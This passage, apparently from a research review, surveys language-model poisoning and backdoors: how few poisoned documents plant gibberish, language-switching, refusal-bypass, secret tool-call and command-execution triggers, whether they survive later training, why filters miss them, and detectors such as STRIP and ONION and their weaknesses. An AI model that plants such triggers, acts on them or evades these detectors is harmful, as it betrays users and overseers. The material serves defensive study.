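The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then a long run of random tokens. The researchers had the models continue new texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so it rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

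With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the normal training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training across model sizes, after the models had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

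### Gibberish with and without a trigger

The noise and the poison had similar contents, but very different effects.

| | Ru and colleagues | Souly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 600 million to 13 billion |
| Altered share of the text | 1% to 20% | 0.00016% in the largest model with 250 documents |
| Content of the altered text | Random tokens | Ordinary text, a fixed trigger, then random tokens |
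| Result | Loss on clean text up by about 1% at most | Gibberish whenever the trigger appears |

At 20% noise, Ru and colleagues' training data contained at least 1.6 billion random tokens, about 3,800 times as many as the 250 poisoned documents contained. The amount of gibberish therefore can't explain why the poison had the stronger effect.

The most likely explanation is that the poisoned documents contained a trigger, a phrase that always came just before the gibberish. A model can't predict which random token comes next, but it can learn to expect random tokens after the trigger. Suppose a model expects an ordinary word and gives the first random token a probability of one in a billion. Its loss on that token is about 20.7. If the model has learned that gibberish follows the trigger, it can spread its probability evenly over, say, 50,000 tokens, which reduces the loss to 10.8. Every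 poisoned document reinforces this association, which a model can't learn from scattered noise because no consistent phrase comes before it.

This could also explain why more clean text doesn't dilute the poison. Ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so they provide almost no examples of the trigger followed by normal text. In the earlier hospital example, the 50 records with the attacker's admission code would all still carry the label "not injured" if the hospital added 90,000 ordinary patients. An average is different, because every clean reading moves it back towards the true value.

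Neither paper tests these explanations. A direct test would be to train models on the same 250 documents without the trigger, or with a different trigger phrase in each document. The two experiments also used different models, data and measures of harm, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### The number of poisoned examples and their share

Souly and colleagues also tested whether the number or the share of poisoned examples determines an attack's success. They resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and added poisoned examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success rates were similar for models trained on the same number of poisoned examples, even though the models with the lowest share had processed about 50 times as much text since the halfway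 point as those with the highest.

The timing of the poison made little difference. In a separate test with fully poisoned batches, four batches were enough for a high success rate, whether the model had completed a quarter, half or nearly all of its training. But the attack needed more poisoned examples when they made up a larger share of each batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, and each batch provides only one update however many poisoned examples it contains.

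The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language-switching attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

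Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to these results. In the formula for pre-training, the number of poisoned samples required did not depend on the dataset's size. In the one for fine-tuning, it grew with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely increased. The researchers caution that many formulas fit the same data, so the exact form means little.

The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the training settings. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its earlier value. It also appears to depend on the behaviour the attacker wants to produce. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, using a backdoor that makes an assistant secretly call a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when those examples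 made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the amount of clean data in these runs varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the work of Souly and colleagues.

The one effect of clean data in the tool-calling experiments was to keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model showed the behaviour even without the trigger. An attacker who can't see the rest of the dataset therefore risks adding too many poisoned examples as well as too few.

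### Whether the backdoor survives further training

After pre-training, developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fendley and colleagues use the term "persistence" for how well an attack keeps working after such further training. They distinguish it from efficiency, which relates the attack's success to the amount of data the attacker must change. The 250-document experiments measured efficiency and ended with pre-training, so they don't show whether the gibberish backdoor would still work in a released assistant.

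In the tests with Pythia, further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed into the data, but only three cases were tested, and they showed no clear rule. Clean data worked better in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came first, the attack's success rate fell to almost zero after 100,000 clean examples. So clean data can almost eliminate a backdoor if it comes after the poisoned examples, even though it hardly affects how many of them an attack needs when the two are mixed.

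Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training against the language-switching backdoor. They fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, which trains a model against the attacker's chosen behaviour without showing it the trigger. The attack's success rate fell below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo after 100 examples, and to almost zero for Pythia after 2,000. But these examples targeted the exact behaviour that the attacker had planted. Developers who don't know about a backdoor can train against obvious harms, such as dangerous advice, but may have no examples that counter a more unusual behaviour.

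A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent run a command of the attacker's choice, could survive later training on clean data. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with poison at a rate of 0.1%, and then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer. The later training had three stages: imitation of good answers, training on preferences between answers, and practice on command-line tasks with automatic checks.

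The researchers tested two types of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, such as on a web page. The other was ordinary text that can occur naturally on the target's computer. The table shows the results after all three stages. An attack on a prompt counts as successful if the agent produces the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the success rate per attempt is lower.

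| Parameters | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Most of the later training left the backdoor intact. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger worked 92.0% of the time after the first stage and 92.7% at the end. The success rate was low before the first stage because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives tasks. Testing the model right after pre-training could therefore have missed the backdoor. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never produced the command without a trigger.

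Several differences could explain why this backdoor survived while the one in Pythia did not. Hu and colleagues' clean training didn't specifically contradict the attacker's command, and their main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 in the earlier work. When they reduced the number to 2,500 in the largest model, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for a comparable model with the full amount. Chance plays a part in this result, which comes from a single training run. In a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents, the trigger worked slightly less often, on 0.8% of prompts.

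Attack success rose with model size in every configuration, but all three models trained on the same amount of text, so this doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues compared training sets of very different sizes, but they tested only simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents can plant a complex backdoor that survives all of an assistant's later training.

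### Training models to tolerate noise

Some developers might hope that a model trained to cope with noisy text would also resist poisoning. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a short stage before pre-training in which a model learns from artificial sequences. The sequences come from 1,000 small recurrent neural networks with random, untrained parameters. Each network produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the previous ones. The output looks like noise but has a structure that a model can learn.

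The researchers then pre-trained models on web text in which they had replaced up to half of the sequences with random tokens. With 15% noise, a 1-billion-parameter model that had first trained on 65 million artificial tokens needed 49% less text to reach the final loss of ordinary training. Training first on the same amount of real text helped only slightly. In a smaller model, training first on independent random tokens made almost no difference, so the benefit depends on the structure in the artificial sequences.

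The saving may be smaller in practice, because a head start matters most when training is short. Ordinary training in this comparison covered only about 1.6 billion tokens, or 1.6 per parameter, while Souly and colleagues used 20 per parameter. Much of the benefit was also unrelated to noise. In one set of tests on a model with 160 million parameters, the artificial stage lowered the final loss by 0.026 on clean text and by 0.052 when half the text was noise.

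To find out how the method works, Guo and colleagues looked at attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a model gives each earlier token. During ordinary training on noisy text, the models increasingly used random tokens to predict other random tokens. Models that had been through the artificial stage did this more than the others at first, but within 2,000 steps they did it less, and the difference lasted. The artificial stage therefore changes what a model later learns from noisy text, rather than teaching it to ignore noise.

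The researchers tested random tokens, shuffled passages and naturally poor web text, but no poison or triggers, so there is little reason to assume that the protection would extend to poisoned data. The artificial stage prepares a model to learn regular patterns across a sequence, and a trigger that always precedes the same behaviour is such a pattern. The stage could even make a backdoor easier to learn, though only an experiment could settle this.

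### Noise in embeddings

During fine-tuning, developers can also add noise to a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent tokens or whole texts. A small random change to these numbers alters the representation slightly without replacing any words.

Ru and colleagues used this idea to repair the possible effects of noisy pre-training. They kept a language model's parameters fixed, used it to turn each text into an embedding, and trained a classifier on the embeddings. During training they also made a copy of each embedding with normally distributed noise added, and penalized any difference between the average gradients on the original and noisy embeddings. This favours classifiers that are hardly affected by small changes to the embeddings.

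The method raised a linear classifier's average accuracy on four language tasks from 75.5% to 77.1% with Llama-3-8B and from 80.8% to 83.1% with its instruction-tuned version, although neither model had noise deliberately added to its pre-training data. With the GPT-2 models, the linear classifier gained 0.7 points after clean pre-training and 0.2 points after pre-training with 20% noise. The method therefore seems to be a general form of regularisation, as Bishop's analysis of noisy inputs would suggest, rather than a fix for noisy pre-training.

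It probably offers little protection against a backdoor. The language model's parameters don't change, so any backdoor in them remains. The noise is also small, while a trigger can greatly change a text's embedding. Ru and colleagues did not test this.

### Defences built for language models

Filtering the training data is harder for language models than for the image collections in earlier experiments. To stop an attack that needs 250 documents, a filter must find almost all of them among hundreds of billions of tokens. If an attacker plants 1,000 and the filter catches 75%, the remaining 250 are still enough. Hu and colleagues add that poisoned documents can be written as ordinary prose with a harmless-looking trigger, which leaves a filter little to detect. They recommend that developers prefer trusted sources and give less weight to anonymous web text, but they didn't test either measure.

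*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes a defence for fine-tuning in which developers add their own poison to the data that teaches a model to follow instructions. Poisoning 1% of the data this way reduced attack success to nearly zero for all the types of trigger tested and left accuracy on clean data about the same. Smaller amounts sometimes preserved accuracy slightly better but didn't reliably stop the stronger triggers, such as particular sentence structures. Like the defence that Geiping and colleagues used for images, this one relies on deliberate corruption that, unlike random noise, resembles the attack.

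Other defences look for words with an unusual influence on a model's output. Older methods of this kind search for text that seems out of place, so an attacker can avoid them by choosing a trigger that fits the subject. *SCOUT* (2025) shows this with three attacks whose triggers are normal medical terms, and presents a detection method that catches them too. However, it leaves for future research the important cases of models that write text and attackers who know about the defence.

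The voting certificates described earlier do hold against such attackers, but not against poison in the pre-training data.

Developers who can't rule out a backdoor can still limit the damage, because an agent has to issue a command to cause harm, whatever the trigger looks like. Hu and colleagues suggest running agents in isolated environments with as few permissions as possible, screening each command before it runs, and asking a person to approve risky ones. They consider this more practical than trying to guarantee clean data, but their experiments didn't measure how many malicious commands these controls would stop.

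## What can tests with noisy or incomplete data reveal?

Testing a model on damaged data can predict how it will handle ordinary errors and gaps if the test closely imitates the real ones. Such tests are poor at finding backdoors, although some detection methods deliberately damage inputs to look for triggers. Testing does not change the model, so it helps only if someone acts on the result by training the model differently, choosing another model or deciding not to deploy it.

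### How a test works

The hospital's testers start by listing the errors and gaps in real records, such as mistyped blood pressures, inaccurate readings from a worn cuff and empty medication fields. They write a program that adds each kind of damage to a set of test records without changing the labels. For each kind, they increase the severity in steps, for instance by deleting 10%, 20%, 30% and then 50% of the values. They run the model at every step and plot its accuracy against the severity. Random deletion removes different values each time, so they repeat each step several times and average the results.

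The testers also need to delete values in patterns, because real gaps often occur together. Suppose a model works with either of two blood test results but fails when both are missing. If each result is missing independently for 20% of patients, the model fails for 4%. If a computer outage at the laboratory removes both results for the same 20% of patients, the model fails for 20%, even though each result is missing just as often as before.

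Suppose the hospital must choose between two models. Model A is 95% accurate on complete records and model B is 94% accurate. With 30% of the values missing, A falls to 60% and B to 88%. If a share w of patients have records with that many gaps and the rest have complete records, A's overall accuracy is 95 − 35w and B's is 94 − 6w. B is therefore the better choice once w exceeds 1/29, or about 3.4%. On a test set of 1,000 patients, chance could easily explain the one-point difference on complete records, but not the 28-point difference on incomplete ones.

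*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares how well 41 language models recognise what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean requests, at 71.8%, but with typing errors its accuracy fell by nearly nine times as many points as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's. Among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy, swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average, and converting the text to lower case made no measurable difference. Each test used 500 requests and only one random set of errors, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

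The way accuracy falls as data is removed can also show what a model relies on. *TIME* (2025) describes a model that combines an image with a table of data, and tests it with 10% to 50% of the table's values deleted at random. Accuracy declined gradually, but it declined more when the researchers had trained the whole model than when they had kept the image part fixed. They attribute this difference to the fully trained model's greater reliance on the table.

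Some tests compare datasets that already have different amounts of missing data. *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Inference for Structural Missingness* (2026) ranks 50 methods on 33 classification datasets with at most 10% of values missing and on 10 others with more. The rankings help in choosing a method for each situation. But the two groups contain different tasks, so a lower average score in the second group doesn't measure the damage from the additional missing values.

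### ImageNet-C

The best-known test of this kind for images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
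- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital changes:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 types of corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of every image. The network must not be trained on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well it handles unfamiliar damage.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, an image network from 2012. For one type of corruption, let E₁ to E₅ be the network's error rates at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ AlexNet's. The corruption error is

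CE = 100 × (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A network can get a low mCE just by being more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative mCE, which first subtracts each network's error on clean images. Suppose corruption raises AlexNet's error from 40% to 80% and a newer network's from 20% to 62%. The newer network's corruption error is 62/80, or 77.5%, which is better than AlexNet's 100%. Its relative corruption error is 42/40, or 105%, which is slightly worse than AlexNet's because corruption raised its error by 42 points rather than 40.

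The first results followed this pattern.

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 made far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on clean images but lost slightly more accuracy when images were corrupted. DenseNet-121 was less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones, so a developer who expected poor images would have had reason to prefer it. The averages also don't show how much results differed between corruptions. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57 for changes in brightness and 89 for frosted glass.

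Hendrycks and Dietterich also used the benchmark to look for improvements. Evening out the images' contrast before the network processed them lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 74.5. Training on additional images repainted in different artistic styles lowered it to 69.3.

A companion test, ImageNet-P, measures stability instead of accuracy. It shows a network a sequence of nearly identical images and counts how often the answer changes from one image to the next. When the object's size changed slightly between images, ResNet-18 changed its answer 15.6% of the time. The test needs no labels, but a network that gave the same answer to every image would get a perfect score.

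### Where image models stand now

*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) describes ImageNet-C as still a standard benchmark and notes that networks first trained on very large image collections tend to handle changed images better. *DINOv3* (2025) describes one such network, Meta's successor to the DINOv2 network used earlier to check labels. It had the best ImageNet-C results of the models compared. Papers often use different test procedures, so no single up-to-date ranking covers all the leading models.

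In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of everyday image editing, such as compression and changes in brightness. They measured how much each edit altered the embedding that a model produces for an image. They found that the models were generally not robust, and that the edits also lowered the accuracy of classifiers that used the embeddings.

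A model that tolerates corrupted images may not tolerate corrupted labels, so a test with blurred X-rays may not predict how well a model copes with wrong labels. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares three networks as starting points for training on chest X-rays. With clean labels, DINOv3 had the highest AUROC, 90.3%. With 40% label noise, it lost 12.4 points, while a network pretrained on ImageNet lost 5.6 and scored higher than DINOv3.

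Researchers now apply the same kind of test to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses 49 types of corruption and finds that the models' ranking depends on the measure of robustness. Models from the Qwen family tended to have a lower mCE because they were more accurate to begin with. InternVL3.5 did better on a measure that accounts for how much each model gains from seeing the image. This adjustment matters because a model that mostly guesses from the question loses little accuracy when the image is blurred.

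Accuracy can also rise while a model becomes less reliable. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions with 19 types of corruption at five severities. Mild corruption sometimes increased the number of correct answers but worsened the probabilities the models assigned to the options. For example, a slight blur might correct five answers and spoil three, but lower the model's probability for the correct option from 90% to 55% on many other questions. Those answers would still count as correct, but a little more blur could change them.

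### Fitting a model to the test

A model can do well on a fixed list of corruptions if its developers train it on similar ones, even if they leave out the exact ones in the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed this with motion blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained networks on images made by overlaying shifted copies of the same picture. The training images had no motion blur, but the overlaid copies looked much like it, and the networks did far better on blurred images than networks trained with colour changes.

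To measure how closely an alteration resembles a corruption, the researchers fed altered images to a network and compared the average change in its internal features. They then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 types of corruption, error tended to be lower when the nearest training alteration was closer to the corruption (a rank correlation above 0.6). Only a small share of the training images had to resemble the corruption for error to fall, probably because networks can memorize rare examples.

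Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark. They created 30 new types of corruption, kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and adjusted the severity so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 performed about equally well on both benchmarks. They tested several augmentation methods on both. AutoAugment applies alterations that an algorithm selected, Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, AugMix blends several altered copies of an image, and DeepAugment distorts images inside another network.

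| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on new corruptions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, but on a new benchmark with different corruptions, Patch Gaussian lost almost all of its advantage, while AugMix kept more than half. All of the augmentation methods had a higher error on the new benchmark. Results for five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation ranged from 3.4 points better to 1.1 points worse, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

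Even on the second benchmark, results depend heavily on which corruptions are included. If two of its ten corruption types were removed, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training.

This is a form of overfitting to the corruptions. ImageNet-C has millions of images but only 15 types of corruption, so researchers who keep adjusting their methods to improve the score are in effect using a very small test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich provided four extra types for making these adjustments. Mintun and colleagues consider the extra types too similar to the other 15 to reveal the problem, and recommend keeping a separate group of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. The hospital could do the same by preparing its model for random gaps and typing errors, then testing it on a pattern of gaps from another hospital.

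### Errors in the test labels

A test also needs correct labels, though random label errors usually don't change how models rank. If there are two possible labels and 5% of the test labels are flipped at random, true accuracies of 95% and 94% become 90.5% and 89.6% on average, so the better model still scores higher.

Systematic labelling errors can reverse the ranking of models, because a model may have learned to make the same mistakes as the people who labelled the data. Suppose radiologists missed the same kind of small bleed in 50 of 1,000 test patients. A model that correctly found those bleeds would be marked wrong on all 50, and could rank below a model that missed them.

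| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the 950 correctly labelled patients | 900 | 910 |
| Agrees with the wrong label for the other 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Measured accuracy | 94% | 92% |
| True accuracy | 91% | 95% |

Model A looks better because it repeats 40 of the radiologists' mistakes, and each one counts as a correct answer.

Label errors are common in well-known test sets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten of these sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used Confident Learning to flag suspicious labels, showed each flagged example to five online workers, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. They estimate that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, with rates ranging from 0.15% in MNIST to about 10%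 in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches.

The estimated share of wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set was about 6%. This is probably too low, because the online workers who checked the labels saw only the images that Confident Learning had flagged. When experts checked a sample of the unflagged images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which suggests that close to 20% of all the validation labels are wrong. The experts spent about 67 seconds on each image, compared with five seconds for the online workers.

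Correcting the labels did not noticeably change the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it did change their ranking on the mislabelled images for which the workers agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on these images by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes, or that developers have chosen designs that score well on the faulty labels.

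To find out when the corrected labels would affect the overall ranking of models, the researchers removed correctly labelled images at random, which increased the share of images with corrected labels in the test set. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when that share rose from the original 2.9% to about 9%. On CIFAR-10, an increase of about five percentage points was enough for the smaller VGG-11 to overtake VGG-19.

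The reversal is therefore a reason for caution with noisier datasets, but it does not show that the published ImageNet ranking was wrong. The choice of images may also have affected the reversal, because Northcutt and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to flag suspicious ImageNet labels, and this may favour similar networks on those images. They left open why the larger networks did worse. A hospital would do well to spend part of its labelling budget on rechecking test records, because a developer who sees only the original labels cannot tell which kind of error they contain.

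### Language models and imperfect prompts

Researchers test language models by adding typing errors to their prompts. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) plots the performance of three model families at typo rates of 0%, 10%, 40% and 70%. Performance fell as the rate rose in all five tasks, but by very different amounts. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen models lost almost nothing at 10%, and the OLMo models lost less than 10 points even at 70%. Performance fell more on reasoning tasks, probably because the model needs every number and step, while it can often classify a sentence from the gist.

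More capable models are not necessarily more robust. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell steadily as the typo rate rose, and that larger models were not consistently less affected. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with and without its "Thinking" mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. On clean prompts, accuracy was about 91% in standard mode and almost the same in Thinking mode. With a 10% rate of keyboard typos, accuracy in Thinking mode fell by 14.7 points on average, the largest drop of any leading commercial system tested.

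The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the effect of typing errors. That may be right, since a misread number can make every later step wrong, but each sample had only 100 questions. At that size, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, although averaging over several tasks reduces it.

Incomplete prompts need to be scored differently. For example, no number correctly answers "Apples cost £2 each. How much did Ana pay?" *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) presents a benchmark of 274 mathematical, logical and everyday problems with missing or contradictory information. The benchmark gives models credit for asking for the missing fact, answering conditionally ("£2 times the number of apples") or declining to answer. The problems fall into six categories, and no model tested did well in all six.

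Models that reason at length can do badly on questions with missing information. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) gives examples in which ordinary models quickly identified the gap, while reasoning models wrote very long answers and then invented a solution. These are individual examples from models available in early 2025, so newer models may behave differently. They do show why it is not enough for a test to delete information and count correct answers, since a model that always guesses would never score worse than one that responds that it cannot answer.

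### Why these tests miss backdoors

Tests with noisy or incomplete data can reveal poisoning that makes a model worse in general. But a low score alone is not enough to identify the cause, because accidental label errors or a poor choice of training method could also lower the score.

A backdoor usually stays hidden in such tests, because random noise is very unlikely to contain its trigger. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The chance that three random tokens match it is

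(1/50,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹⁵

or about 8 in 10¹⁵. A tester who ran a million prompts with 1,000 random tokens in each would have a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 of hitting the trigger even once. Some backdoors also respond to approximate triggers, which would improve the odds, and a trigger made of ordinary words might turn up in realistic test prompts. But the tester would still have to recognise one strange answer among a million.

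A model that does well under random noise may still be weak against changes chosen by an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained with Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence against small image changes designed to cause mistakes. Other researchers had already broken the defence, but the network was about 40% more stable on the ImageNet-P benchmark than one without it. Someone who judged the defence by that benchmark alone would have thought it worked. These attacks alter images at inference instead of poisoning training data, but the same caution applies to poisoning.

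### How STRIP detects triggers

A tester who can't guess the trigger can look for inputs that already contain it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) did this in *STRIP*, which relies on the fact that many triggers work on any input. They planted a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits, so that a small square in the corner made it answer "7". When they blended a clean picture of an 8 with pictures of other digits, the network's answers varied. When the picture of the 8 had the square in its corner, the network answered "7" for every blend. STRIP flags inputs whose predictions stay too stable under such heavy damage.

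For each incoming image, STRIP works as follows:

1. It blends the image with each of N clean images that the defender has kept aside, usually 100 of them.
2. It runs the network on every blend and records the probability of each class.
3. It calculates the average entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how unsure the network is.
4. It flags the image if the average is below a threshold.

If yₙᵢ is the probability of class i for blend n, the average entropy is

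H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

A blend contributes 0 if the network assigns all the probability to one class and about 3.3 if it assigns equal probability to ten classes. The formula measures uncertainty about each blend separately, so it doesn't capture whether the predictions differ between blends. A network that predicted a different class for each blend with high confidence would also score near zero, and STRIP would wrongly flag the image. STRIP could therefore be less reliable for networks that make every prediction with high confidence.

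The defender sets the threshold without seeing a trigger. In one test on CIFAR-10, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the values follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27, falsely flags the 1% of clean images that fall below it.

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on 2,000 clean images and 2,000 images with a trigger for each of five combinations of dataset and trigger. With thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate, STRIP detected every trigger on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. On MNIST, it detected every heart-shaped trigger but missed 1.85% of the square ones. The abstract reports a miss rate below 1% "overall", but for the square trigger STRIP reached that level only with a 3% false-alarm rate. Even where STRIP missed none of 2,000 triggers, the true miss rate could be as high as about 0.15%.

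When attacks are rare, a false-alarm rate of 1% can mean that most flagged images are clean. If a system receives 100,000 images a day and ten contain a trigger, STRIP would flag about 1,000 clean images along with those ten. STRIP also takes time because the network has to process every blend. With ten blends per image, which was enough for the traffic signs, the check took about 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

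The method worked when the trigger covered the whole image, when one network had ten different triggers, and when the trigger was 90% transparent, where it missed 0.1% of cases. Gao and colleagues also report that it withstood one attack designed to hide the difference in entropy.

### When STRIP fails

STRIP works only if the trigger is effective on almost any image and survives the blending. A backdoor that works only on some classes can violate the first condition. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger that turned images from seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes into "horse" and rarely affected the other classes they checked. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but the researchers concluded that a defender would need triggered examples to use the difference. They excluded such attacks from the method's scope. STRIP also cannot detect targeted poisoning, because there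 is no trigger to keep the predictions stable.

*Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) found a weakness in the second assumption. It reports that STRIP clearly separates clean from triggered inputs when a backdoor has a high attack success rate, but not when the rate is low. A backdoor with a low success rate fails more often, but it may still be useful to an attacker who can try many times. STRIP's published error rates therefore apply only to backdoors that have a high success rate and work on any input.

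### Similar checks for language models

For text inputs, Gao and colleagues suggested replacing random words instead of blending images, and *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended STRIP to other kinds of data. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes ONION, a 2021 method that removes each word of a text in turn and uses GPT-2 to measure how much the perplexity drops. This drop is the word's score, so a strange word scores 220 if the sentence has a perplexity of 300 with it and 80 without it. ONION deletes words that score above a threshold before the main model reads the text.

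Ordinary noise can interfere with this check, because a misspelt word also raises perplexity. A low threshold would delete typing errors, and sometimes words the model needs, along with the triggers, while a high one would miss triggers that fit the text, such as the medical terms in the SCOUT experiments.

Newer methods examine the model's answers. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes BBCaL, which alters a text step by step and checks whether the classification stays the same, much as STRIP does with images. The paper itself proposes asking the model to explain its answer and checking whether the explanation is based on the text, since a model may be unable to give a good reason for an answer caused by a trigger.

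These methods differ in how much access to the model they need. According to *ConfGuard* (2025), some require the probabilities of all possible tokens, which a customer of a commercial model may not be able to get. ConfGuard needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step, and it works while the model is writing its answer.

STRIP's approach does not work well on every kind of backdoor in a language model. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) examines backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. In one experiment, the researchers added an unrelated question about flying a kite to each prompt and measured how much the probabilities for the first word of the answer changed. The results for prompts with and without the trigger overlapped too much for the test to distinguish them.

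The likely reason is that this kind of backdoor has no fixed output. A poisoned image classifier answers "7" whatever else is in the picture, but a language model that has stopped refusing still answers the specific question, so its output changes with the prompt. A backdoor that always produces the same command or switches to gibberish might be easier to detect this way, because its output depends less on the rest of the prompt.

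## What do laws and official guidance require?

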